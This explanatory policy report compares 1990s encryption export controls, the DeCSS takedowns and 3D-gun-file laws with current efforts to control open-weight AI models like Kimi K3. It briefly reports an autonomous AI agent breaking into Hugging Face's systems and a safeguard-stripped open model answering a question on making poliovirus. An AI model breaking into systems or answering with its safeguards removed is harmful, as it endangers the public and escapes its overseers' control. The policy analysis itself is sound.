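# Can States Confine Published Code to a Territory? Encryption, DeCSS and Gun Files as Precedents for Open-Weight AI Models

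## What it means to publish code or model weights, and what a state can try to control

Computer files cross borders about as easily as text does, and since the early 1990s governments and courts have several times tried to stop particular files from doing so. The United States restricted the export of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. From 1999, film companies asked judges to get DeCSS, a DVD-decryption program, off the web. From 2013, federal and then state officials tried to block files for 3D-printing guns. In each case, someone had put the files on the internet for anyone to download, or wanted to.

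Artificial intelligence has revived the question of whether states can control published code. Many companies now release their AI models as files that the public can download, and a government may want to keep such a file within its borders, keep it out, or eliminate it altogether. Whether it can do any of these depends partly on law and partly on how people copy and run the files.

### Source code, object code and weights

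Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language that a trained person can read. In the language C, a complete function for adding two numbers is `int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }`. A processor cannot run that text until another program, a compiler, translates it into object code, the machine-readable form. For this function, a compiler on an ordinary PC might produce four bytes, 8D 04 37 C3, which the processor can run directly but hardly anyone can read at sight. US export law treats the two forms differently, and judges have had to ask whether either is speech.

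Model weights differ from code. A model is in essence a very large formula, and the weights are the numbers in it that a computer has worked out from examples. Suppose someone wants to predict the price of a flat from its floor area. A training program goes through ten thousand past sales and settles on the rule that the price is 3,000 times the area in square metres, plus 20,000. The 3,000 and the 20,000 are the weights. No programmer chose them, and a person who sees the two numbers without the formula learns very little.

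A language model has the same ingredients in far greater quantity. The largest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, usually called parameters, according to the company's page *Kimi K3*. Its weights, released on 27 July 2026, fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is a little over half a byte per parameter, and the whole model fits on one consumer hard disk.

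To run a model, a user needs ordinary code as well as the weights, to load the numbers and do the arithmetic. Developers often release the two together. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants free permission to any person who obtains a copy, and it defines the software to include the weights, the configuration files and the code for running and training the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer lets the public download, whatever the licence says about use. Licence terms vary widely. According to Willison, if a company sells access to models and its group's revenue exceeds 20 million dollars in twelve months, Moonshot's licence requires it to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Moonshot therefore avoids the phrase "open source", which many programmers reserve for licences without such conditions.

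### Downloaded weights and hosted models

Most people who use AI never handle a weights file. They type into a website or an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program exchange data with another. The model runs on the developer's servers, and only the answer comes back. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer their leading models this way and do not let users download them, a policy that Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) calls "closed weight". Moonshot offers Kimi K3 both through its servers and as a download.

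Users of a hosted model reach it only through its operator, which can check who they are, refuse or log their requests, change the model, or shut down the service. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restricted access for all users, inside and outside the United States. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that two weeks later the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Reddie doubts that export law clearly supports such controls on a hosted model, whose weights never leave the country. In practice, though, the department was able to restrict access to both models by writing to a single company.

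A letter to Moonshot would have no such effect on copies of Kimi K3 that other people already hold. The model runs on machines they own or rent, needs nothing more from the developer, and will keep running even if Moonshot closes or regrets the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern open-weight models, points out that developers cannot recall the weights and that users can also get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

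Hardware is the main remaining limit. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights however they like, including for cyberattacks. Kimi K3 requires a lot of computing power. Moonshot's page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips as compatible. Few households own such a server, but many companies, universities and governments could, and other firms will run the model for a fee. Willison found that OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, already listed seven providers of Kimi K3 when he wrote about the release.

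This affects how AI systems behave as well as trade. Suppose a country forbids AI systems to produce a certain kind of image. A company that hosts a model can apply that law only to users in that country, because it receives every request and has some idea of where each one comes from. If the company disobeys, the state can fine it. A downloaded model may run without any company's involvement. Its user controls it and can change its settings, retrain it, or ignore the rule in private.

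That control can also serve good ends. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a report by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes how the platform's staff responded after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. They tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. They finished it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own infrastructure.

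### The legal terms

In this report, publication means making a file available to the public without restricting who may receive it or pass it on. US export law uses a similar definition in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on exporting goods, software and technical knowledge, especially those with both civilian and military uses. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by being posted on a public website. Most published software falls outside the EAR. The exceptions are some encryption software and files that are ready to go into a machine that makes a gun or its frame. Both exceptions grew out of the earlier disputes over encryption and gun files.

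Under US rules, a person can export code without sending it abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defines exports in *§ 734.13 Export* to include sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner". They also include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, code is released if a foreign person inspects it and learns what it contains, or discusses it aloud or in writing.

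So if an engineer in Texas shows controlled source code to a visiting colleague from abroad, the law treats that as an export to the country of the colleague's latest citizenship or permanent residence, even though nothing has left the building. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, so the engineer could hand over the compiled program without making a deemed export. The word "weights" does not appear in any of these three provisions.

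In US constitutional law, a prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before publication, as opposed to a penalty afterwards. This matters for code only if publishing code is a form of speech. If it is, a requirement to get a licence before posting a file can be a prior restraint, and so can a court order that forbids posting it. American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, so the government bears a heavy burden in justifying them.

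Intermediate scrutiny is a milder test. Courts use it when a law burdens speech because of the speech's function (for code, what the file does when someone runs it) rather than any idea it expresses. The government must show that it has an important interest and that the law burdens no more speech than necessary to serve that interest. Governments often, but not always, pass this test.

A geo-restricted download is offered only to people inside, or only to people outside, certain named places. The publisher can look up each visitor's internet address, which usually reveals at least the country. It can also ask visitors to declare where they live, or only state the limit in the licence. None of these measures works on a mirror, which is a copy of the file posted by someone other than the original publisher. Governments are now considering such limits for AI. Chatham House wrote in August 2026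 that Chinese agencies had reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download those companies' weights.

### Keeping a file in, keeping it out, recalling it

A state concerned about a file may want to stop it from leaving its territory, stop it from entering, or recall it after publication. These aims require different legal tools, and attempts to achieve them fail in different ways, though people often refer to all three as "control".

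A state that wants to keep a file within its borders uses export control, which allows people at home to have the file but bars some or all foreigners from getting it. The US government tried this with encryption in the 1990s, when it required a licence to send strong encryption software abroad or, in many cases, to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued in 1995, and the government substantially relaxed its rules in 2000.

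China is attempting something similar for AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps, so the controls would apply to downloaded models rather than hosted ones. It also excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

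Under China's proposal, new open releases would need an automatic licence, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The article cites a report from an account affiliated with Chinese state television that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Although the Chinese government has a great deal of power over its companies, it has proposed to regulate models when they are released and to leave alone those already published.

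A state may instead want to keep a file out, so that its residents can't get something that may be lawful to publish elsewhere. The publisher may then be beyond the reach of its courts. The gun files began as an export-control matter in May 2013, when the Texas company Defense Distributed posted plans for a printable pistol and the US State Department demanded that it take them down. They became a test of whether a state could keep files out in 2018, after the federal government settled with the company and New Jersey moved to stop it from distributing the files to people there.

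The nearest current American example for AI is much weaker than a ban. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the US government had not imposed a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October 2026 and was relying in part on procurement bans. These limit what the government itself may buy, but they do not stop a resident from downloading a model.

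Recall means an order to take a file down after people have begun to copy it. Film and DVD companies tried this with DeCSS, which appeared online in October 1999. By January 2000 they had gone to court in California and New York to have it removed. Judges issued orders against people who had posted the program, but this left open what such orders could do about copies held by others.

One aim can also give way to another. Once a controlled file is online, a state that wanted to keep it within its borders is too late and can at best try to recall it, as the State Department did in 2013.

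### How much is already public

Developers release most open-weight models on one platform, Hugging Face. It has been the main global platform for sharing weights since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. In a later report covering January to August 2026, it counted 2.96 million public model repositories (the folders in which developers post their files), up from 2.43 million, according to The AI Wire.

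The AI Wire reports that in almost every month of 2026 the largest open model released by a Chinese laboratory was bigger than any released by an American one, and that most American releases above 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models. An American attempt to keep Chinese weights out would therefore also hurt many American developers.

Download figures need more care because sources disagree. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year. Yet in the same month Chatham House, citing the South China Morning Post, put Qwen's cumulative total at nearly one billion. The two counts must differ in date, in what they include, or both.

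A download also does not correspond to a person. The AI Wire reports that one small model for comparing sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, which makes sense only if automated systems are fetching the same file repeatedly.

Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date, according to The AI Wire, and those with over 100 billion account for just 1 per cent. The models that worry governments most tend to be in the second group, which means that far fewer copies of them are in circulation than the headline totals suggest, although anyone who has one copy can make more.

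The number of derivatives, meaning models that other people have built from a published one, gives a better idea of how far weights travel from their publisher. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, while Alibaba told Rai there were more than 300,000. Users have also converted Qwen models into GGUF, a file format popular for running models on one's own hardware. The AI Wire reports 28,531 of these conversions, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published 54. Other people posted the remaining 28,477, and an order addressed to Alibaba alone would not bind them.

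## Three views on whether a state can confine a published file

Almost nobody in this debate thinks a developer can recall published weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that companies signed in defence of open models, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, agrees. The dispute is over how much a state can still do. Some hold that publication ends territorial control altogether. Others think the law can still make a file scarce enough within a territory to justify the effort. A third group would stop trying to control the file itself and instead control things around it, such as the decision to release it, the sites that host it and the chips that run it.

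The argument became urgent in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) had reported a year earlier that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested the administration opposed export controls on open weights. Now Washington began to weigh trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) noted that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions of its own.

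Nvidia's letter followed on 24 July with 25 signatories, among them Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Less than a week before, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models. Companies' positions in this dispute can change quickly, so judging the arguments is safer than counting their supporters.

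### Publication ends territorial control

Open-source organisations hold this view today, and civil-liberties groups have held versions of it since the encryption disputes. It combines three claims, about copying, who obeys bans, and rights, and a person could accept any of them and reject the rest.

The simplest claim is about copying. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes. That is about right for a small model, but the much larger Kimi K3 takes roughly three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. A government would still struggle to draft and serve an order in that time, and it would then have to find everyone who had finished downloading the model.

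Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, an essay from early 2025, argues that a model is no longer open if a state keeps it from some users. If the United States wanted everyone except users in China to be able to download an American model, the developer would have to check each person who asked, much as a bank checks a new customer, and forbid them to pass the file on. The essay adds that people would evade the controls anyway, through theft and through intermediaries who buy or download on someone else's behalf. People had already evaded export controls on chips in these ways. An export control would also do little about a person who misuses the model in the United States.

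The claim about obedience is that a ban changes the behaviour only of people who were not the problem. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, expects that an American ban on Chinese weights would shut out American developers while everyone else went on studying and improving the models. American security researchers would also lose the chance to examine them. A ban could exempt researchers and government evaluators, which would partly address the concern about security research. That exemption would not help a start-up that has built its product on a Chinese model to keep customers' data on its own machines.

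Amodei accepts the point about obedience. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he writes that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The point is more persuasive coming from a competitor of the open-weight developers.

Nvidia's letter is often cited for this view, but its signatories call prohibition a mistake for other reasons. They say that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models keep the market competitive. These claims could both be true even if prohibition worked perfectly. The signatories also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Hugging Face hosts the files. Axios reported that laboratories with closed models also stand to gain, in their case from scrutiny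 of open ones. It also reported that the administration's adviser David Sacks was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies.

The claim about rights is older. If an official must approve every program before it appears online, that official can refuse programs for bad reasons or delay a decision for a year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, backed Daniel Bernstein's suit over encryption, arguing that code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is censorship. This argument does not depend on files leaking, since a licensing rule that nobody could evade would be worse for civil liberties than one that people could evade.

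Some people who want more control over AI concede part of this objection. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that restricting the open release of models would be an administrative prior restraint, even though they doubt that weights themselves are protected speech. But the objection has force mainly in the United States and does not protect a developer in Hangzhou from the Chinese commerce ministry.

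### Law can still confine distribution

People who defend laws against distributing files usually measure success by how many people get a file, and they do not expect the number to reach zero. In 2018 New Jersey became the first American state to make it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to people in the state, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer. The legislature restricted who could receive the files, as states already do with guns, rather than trying to eliminate them.

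Everytown Law, the litigation arm of a gun-control organisation, points out in *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) that background checks and age limits do not apply to someone who downloads a file and prints a gun, and that children as young as 14 have made guns this way. If the law covers only finished guns, a person who could not lawfully buy one can easily get round it. California, Delaware and Washington have passed laws of their own, and in April 2026 New York's legislature was considering a bill that would also punish people who possess the files and intend to make guns illegally.

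The case for laws that make a gun file harder to find depends on how many people would give up looking, and Everytown Law gives no figures for this. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people in a state would print a gun if the file came up in an ordinary search, but only 50 would if they had to hunt through obscure forums. A law that drove the file out of search results would stop 950 people from printing a gun, even though anyone determined enough could still find a copy.

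Everytown Law also argues that a file is not speech merely because it is written in a programming language. A gun file contains instructions for where a printer should put plastic, and the group's lawyers see no reason to treat those instructions as the expression of an idea. In February 2026 a federal appeals court largely agreed with them about code that has no expressive use. If this view is right, the censorship objection fails for many files, and a state may regulate them much as it regulates other dangerous products.

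MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, applies similar reasoning to AI. He thinks banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea. He would instead require a safety review of both open and closed models and ban any that fail, because a review without consequences would be ineffective. He says the administration's voluntary review programme apparently left out open-weight models.

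One objection to a ban is that only outlaws would then have dangerous models. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about guns, and that governments ban guns anyway, with good results. Governments also prohibit copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, though both persist. Most people who want a model's weights get them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to American law. A banned model would still circulate where people trade stolen credit cards, but ordinary businesses would avoid it.

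Guns are a poor comparison, because seizing a gun takes it out of circulation, while deleting a file leaves every other copy in place. Copyright is a closer one, because films are as easy to copy as weights, and the law has curbed much of the copying without ending it. But millions of infringers each do a little harm, so a law that stops nine in ten of them removes about nine-tenths of it. With a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, a single user might do nearly all the harm, and that user may well be among the one in ten who persist. MacCarthy's argument therefore works much better for common, small-scale misuse than for rare catastrophes, although he has both in mind.

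He also overstates how much a bad actor depends on the big platforms, since one person can hand another a copy of Kimi K3 on a hard disk. His argument is stronger when applied to running the model, which takes hardware that few people own, but it weakens for smaller models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that some open-weight models already run on a personal device, so their users do not need a cloud company.

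Someone had removed the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model. When Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked it how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, it answered. Critics of safety reviews take such cases to show that testing an open model is pointless, because criminals will use a different version from the one that passed. MacCarthy replies that users can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. That reply is incomplete, because the host of a closed model can still cut off a customer who does so. A better reply would be that reviewers can test the model with its safeguards removed, since some people will use it that way.

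MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China to reach hosts, companies and customers outside American jurisdiction, where he does not claim that an American ban would work. He hopes that access to the American market would give Beijing a reason to agree.

### The file cannot be held, but other points can

A state that cannot get hold of every copy of a file may still control something people need to create the file or use a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control on publication and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint here is a stage that nearly everyone must pass through and that a few organisations run. Large AI models have more of these than encryption programs or gun files did. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, and running one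 takes a costly server, while a 1990s encryption program ran on any home computer.

The earliest such point is the decision to release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, under which a developer with stronger evidence of a model's safety may release it more freely. Just Security opposes export controls but recommends a similar approach, in which only vetted researchers would get models that could help design biological weapons and the rest would stay public. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. He takes no position on whether open models are more dangerous and thinks the tests should establish that. All of these proposals require the checks to come before release, because failing a test after publication would not remove the copies already in circulation.

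A state can use this moment only with developers it governs. Beijing, not Washington, had a say in whether Moonshot published Kimi K3, and Beijing's draft export rules of October 2026 would formalise that power. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can shut off the supply of models, though it is not doing so now. Webster notes that Xi Jinping had already called for open source in his July speech to the World AI Conference, but that he called for security and controllability in the next of his four points.

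In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) considers a government that acts before release. CNAS sees in the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open models, and asks what this would mean for "AI sovereignty", other countries' wish to have AI that they control. Many of those countries depend on other people's weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 national language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and another four combine that with training from scratch. If China stopped releasing models, these projects could keep the versions they have but would miss later ones, and an old model soon loses much of its value.

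Once a model has been released, governments can turn their attention to the companies that host it. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that American officials have considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, as well as adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign parties that Americans may not supply without a licence. Liability would discourage American companies from offering the models, whereas a listing restricts what Americans send to the developers and does not by itself stop anyone from downloading models they have already published.

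Sharma also argues that absolute positions for or against open weights answer the wrong question. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would do to digital sovereignty. In their subtitle, they call governance of these models "a balancing act", which places them between MacCarthy, who is confident that a targeted ban would be effective, and those who would leave published models alone and regulate what surrounds them.

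The last and most disputed point is chips. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to train better models than America's without American supplies, and that denying it those chips also slows the training of models that American law cannot reach. By contrast, a July 2026 essay in Lawfare calls chip controls a cautionary tale, since Chinese models have drawn closer to American ones while the controls were in force. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

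Whether chip controls worked depends on how large the gap would have been without them, so a small gap does not settle the question. Amodei attributes the small gap to distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which needs less computing power than training from scratch. If he is right, the controls worked and Chinese developers found a way round them. A later essay in Just Security, from August 2026, takes a middle position. It argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays, but that the spread of open models is far harder to contain than that of physical goods. It warns that shutting down American open releases would mainly push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

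Even a chokepoint that works may block more people than the state intends. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was aimed at foreign users, but Khawam recounts that the company disabled the two models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic had complete control over those models, so it seems unlikely that someone who only posts a file could screen its recipients more precisely.

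### Where the views part

These groups agree on more than their public quarrel suggests. MacCarthy and Amodei both oppose a ban on open models as a class, want compulsory testing before release, and admit that they need China's cooperation. They differ over what to do about a model that has already been released. MacCarthy would outlaw it if it failed a review, while Amodei expects little from banning its use by American businesses. This difference stems from several more specific disagreements, and the older disputes over code provide evidence on most of them.

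The encryption cases bear on whether requiring a licence before publication is censorship or ordinary regulation of a dangerous product. Judges had to decide whether the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The history also shows whether foreigners actually went without strong encryption while the rules lasted. These are separate questions, since a licensing rule can be a prior restraint whether or not it keeps encryption from foreigners.

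A more practical disagreement concerns court orders issued after copying has begun. MacCarthy would expect an order to leave a file available mainly in obscure places, while Peng would expect it to have almost no effect. The DeCSS case lets us examine how easily an ordinary person could find the program before and after the orders, and whether the orders bound anyone except the people the film and DVD companies had sued.

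New Jersey's law tests whether one state can keep files out while its neighbours allow them. It matters both whether and how the state can make a Texas publisher obey. A publisher that cannot tell who lives in New Jersey may withdraw the file everywhere, which would in effect impose New Jersey's law on the other forty-nine states. Figures on printed guns in New Jersey before and after 2018, compared with similar states that passed no such law, would be better evidence of the law's effect than the number of files still online.

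Even people who want to regulate model weights disagree about whether they are speech. Mark and Scher think they probably are not. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds the question unclear but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. A Supreme Court ruling about weights would settle the question for the United States. Without one, the best evidence is how judges have treated other files that hardly anyone reads, and whether people who publish weights communicate anything by doing so.

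A narrower question under export law is whether the exclusion for published software covers weights that anyone can download. The answer depends on the wording of the regulations and the Commerce Department's practice. Evidence about how dangerous a model is matters only as a reason to change the rules. The International Center for Law & Economics' argument that policymakers should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their purpose is also about what the law should be.

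Evaluating geo-restricted downloads requires both legal and practical evidence. The legal questions are whether a publisher who blocks visitors from a country has done enough to comply, and whether a file behind such a block still counts as published. The practical questions are how soon mirrors appear and how many of the blocked users get the file anyway. MacCarthy would see a block that cut a country's downloads by nine-tenths as a success, but Peng would expect the bad actors to be among those who still got the file.

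The test of control over hosts and hardware is whether a model becomes hard to obtain and run once the large platforms drop it, and how long it stays that way. Developers keep making smaller models more capable. If a laptop can do in two years what Kimi K3 now does on a data-centre server, control over servers and chips will have delayed the spread of that capability by about two years, and governments would have to decide whether the delay justified the controls.

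## Can a state require a licence before code is published? The encryption cases

For most of the 1990s, an American who wanted to put strong encryption code on the internet had to ask the government first. An engineer, a mathematician and a law professor each sued over this requirement. One judge upheld the controls, and the only appellate ruling against them never took effect. In January 2000, before a larger panel of judges could decide the case, the government rewrote its rules and dropped most of the requirement for public source code, although people often describe the change as a victory in court.

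### How posting a program became an export

The controls were meant to protect American eavesdropping. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications but may be unable to read them if they are well encrypted. Until the end of 1996, the State Department therefore kept encryption software on the United States Munitions List, which covers military goods that require an export licence. The list also includes tanks, radar systems and military body armour (Richey 1996, *Karn v. US Dept. of State*).

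In November 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules for other products were looser. Software that was already public could usually be exported freely, and the department could lift controls on products if comparable ones were made abroad. Neither exception applied to encryption, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a brief the government later filed in one of the lawsuits. Clinton had determined that exporting encryption could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. He also wanted source code controlled like finished products, because anyone with a compiler can turn it into a working program.

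The new rules defined export to include making encryption software available for transfer abroad, for example on a website, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. A professor in Ohio could therefore export a program by putting it on a university server, even if nobody abroad downloaded it. The same code printed in a book was exempt, though the government reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could easily scan.

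Applicants could not tell how long a decision would take or what it would depend on. Under the procedure described in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), officials judged case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal a refusal within the department but not to a court.

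### The investigation of Philip Zimmermann

Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and released it in 1991. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) says he hurried because a Senate bill included a resolution that communications systems should let the government obtain the plain text of messages. He wanted people to have PGP before anyone could outlaw such software. In June of that year, someone posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and it spread abroad.

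Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. Arthur, the science correspondent of the *Independent*, put the maximum sentence for unlicensed export at 51 months. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer, quoted in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, said Zimmermann had never exported it intentionally but "gave it to friends" as a political statement.

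The prosecutors closed the case in January 1996. *News Release* (Dubois, 1996), issued by Zimmermann's lawyer, reproduces the letter in which they declined to prosecute him over the Usenet posting. As a result, no court decided in his case whether such a posting was an illegal export.

The investigation did not stop PGP from spreading. According to Zimmermann, the program had become a worldwide de facto standard for encrypting email by late 1994, and he thought the publicity had helped. But the threat of prosecution did affect people in the United States. Zimmermann spent thousands of dollars on his defence. In a note he later added to his preface, he named Hal Finney, a contributor he had left out in 1994 because Finney lived within easy reach of American prosecutors.

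### Karn and the floppy disk

In February 1994 Phil Karn, a network engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several strong ciphers. The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code on it, and in May the department told him the disk was a munition. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2010) ridicules this distinction, since foreigners could type in the code from the book.

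Karn sued in 1995 and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protects source code. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the government objected to what the code could do, not to any idea in it. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently. Karn had conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use.

Karn also argued that the control was pointless, since the algorithms were already widely available abroad, on the internet and elsewhere. Richey refused to consider this. He wrote that the President had judged the spread of encryption harmful and that courts should not second-guess that judgement. He added that without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. On this approach, a government does not have to show that an export control keeps a particular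 file from anyone.

Richey's ruling did not bind other judges, because he sat on a district court. While Karn's appeal was pending, responsibility for encryption passed to the Commerce Department, and in January 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules. The appeals court did not reverse Richey or decide the constitutional questions. Karn let the case end as moot after the government relaxed the rules in 2000.

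### How PGP left the country as a book

The State Department's answer about Schneier's textbook gave Zimmermann a way to export PGP. He reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban a book that anyone could find in a library, so he had the source code printed in a scannable form. MIT Press published the book in 1995, and he applied for permission to export it, but booksellers did not wait for the answer. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, a message from the University of Bremen, the mathematician Hortmann (1995) reports that international distributors were ignoring the foreword's warning that the book might not be exportable. Hortmann was already rebuilding PGP from a scanned copy.

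Zimmermann's company repeated the exercise on a larger scale in June 1997, when it printed the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totalling 6,000 pages, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, and several others bought the books and took them to Norway. Scanning software turned the pages back into text, and people corrected its mistakes. According to Financial Cryptography (2008), more than 70 people from all over Europe spent over 1,000 hours on the project, or about ten minutes a page. Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, put the number of proofreaders at about 80.

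By 13 August the code was on a University of Oslo website, according to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*. The export rules had therefore delayed a lawful European edition by about two months. An unlawful copy had appeared earlier on a Dutch server.

The company's licence, in the name of Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., cited the regulation that exempted printed encryption code, but IEEE Cipher found it unclear whether any court had approved this way of exporting a program. The exemption was also less useful for large programs than for small ones. Bernstein's encryption program filled fewer than four printed pages, which a typist could copy in an afternoon. Nobody could export a large AI model this way, because at 3,000 characters a page, the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take more than 500 million pages.

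### Bernstein and the licence as a prior restraint

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised Snuffle, an encryption method built around a one-way hash function. Such a function turns an input into a short output from which nobody can practically recover the input. The government controlled the export of encryption but not of hash functions, and Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into encryption. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it told him he needed a licence for the source code, an academic paper about the method and a set of instructions in plain English. It withdrew its objection to the paper only after he sued.

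Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and, after the move to the Commerce Department, again in 1997. She then suspended her order while the government appealed. On 6 May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one.

Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first reasoned that a rule invites censorship if it lets officials refuse permission to speak on grounds as loose as "foreign policy interests", even if they never abuse that discretion. Such a rule is a prior restraint only if it is closely enough connected with expression, so Fletcher had to decide whether source code is expressive. She concluded that encryption source code is, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs.

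The government replied that it was regulating only the code's ability to control a computer. Fletcher answered that a computer can't run source code until somebody compiles it, and that people write source code partly for other people to read. More importantly, she rejected the idea that expression loses its protection just because it has some practical function. She noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give officials unlimited power to license speech.

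It also made no difference that the rules covered only exports. Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake, whatever rights foreigners had to hear him, and the government did not claim that cutting him off from a foreign audience raised no First Amendment question. The rules also defined exports to include internet posts and conversations with foreigners inside the United States.

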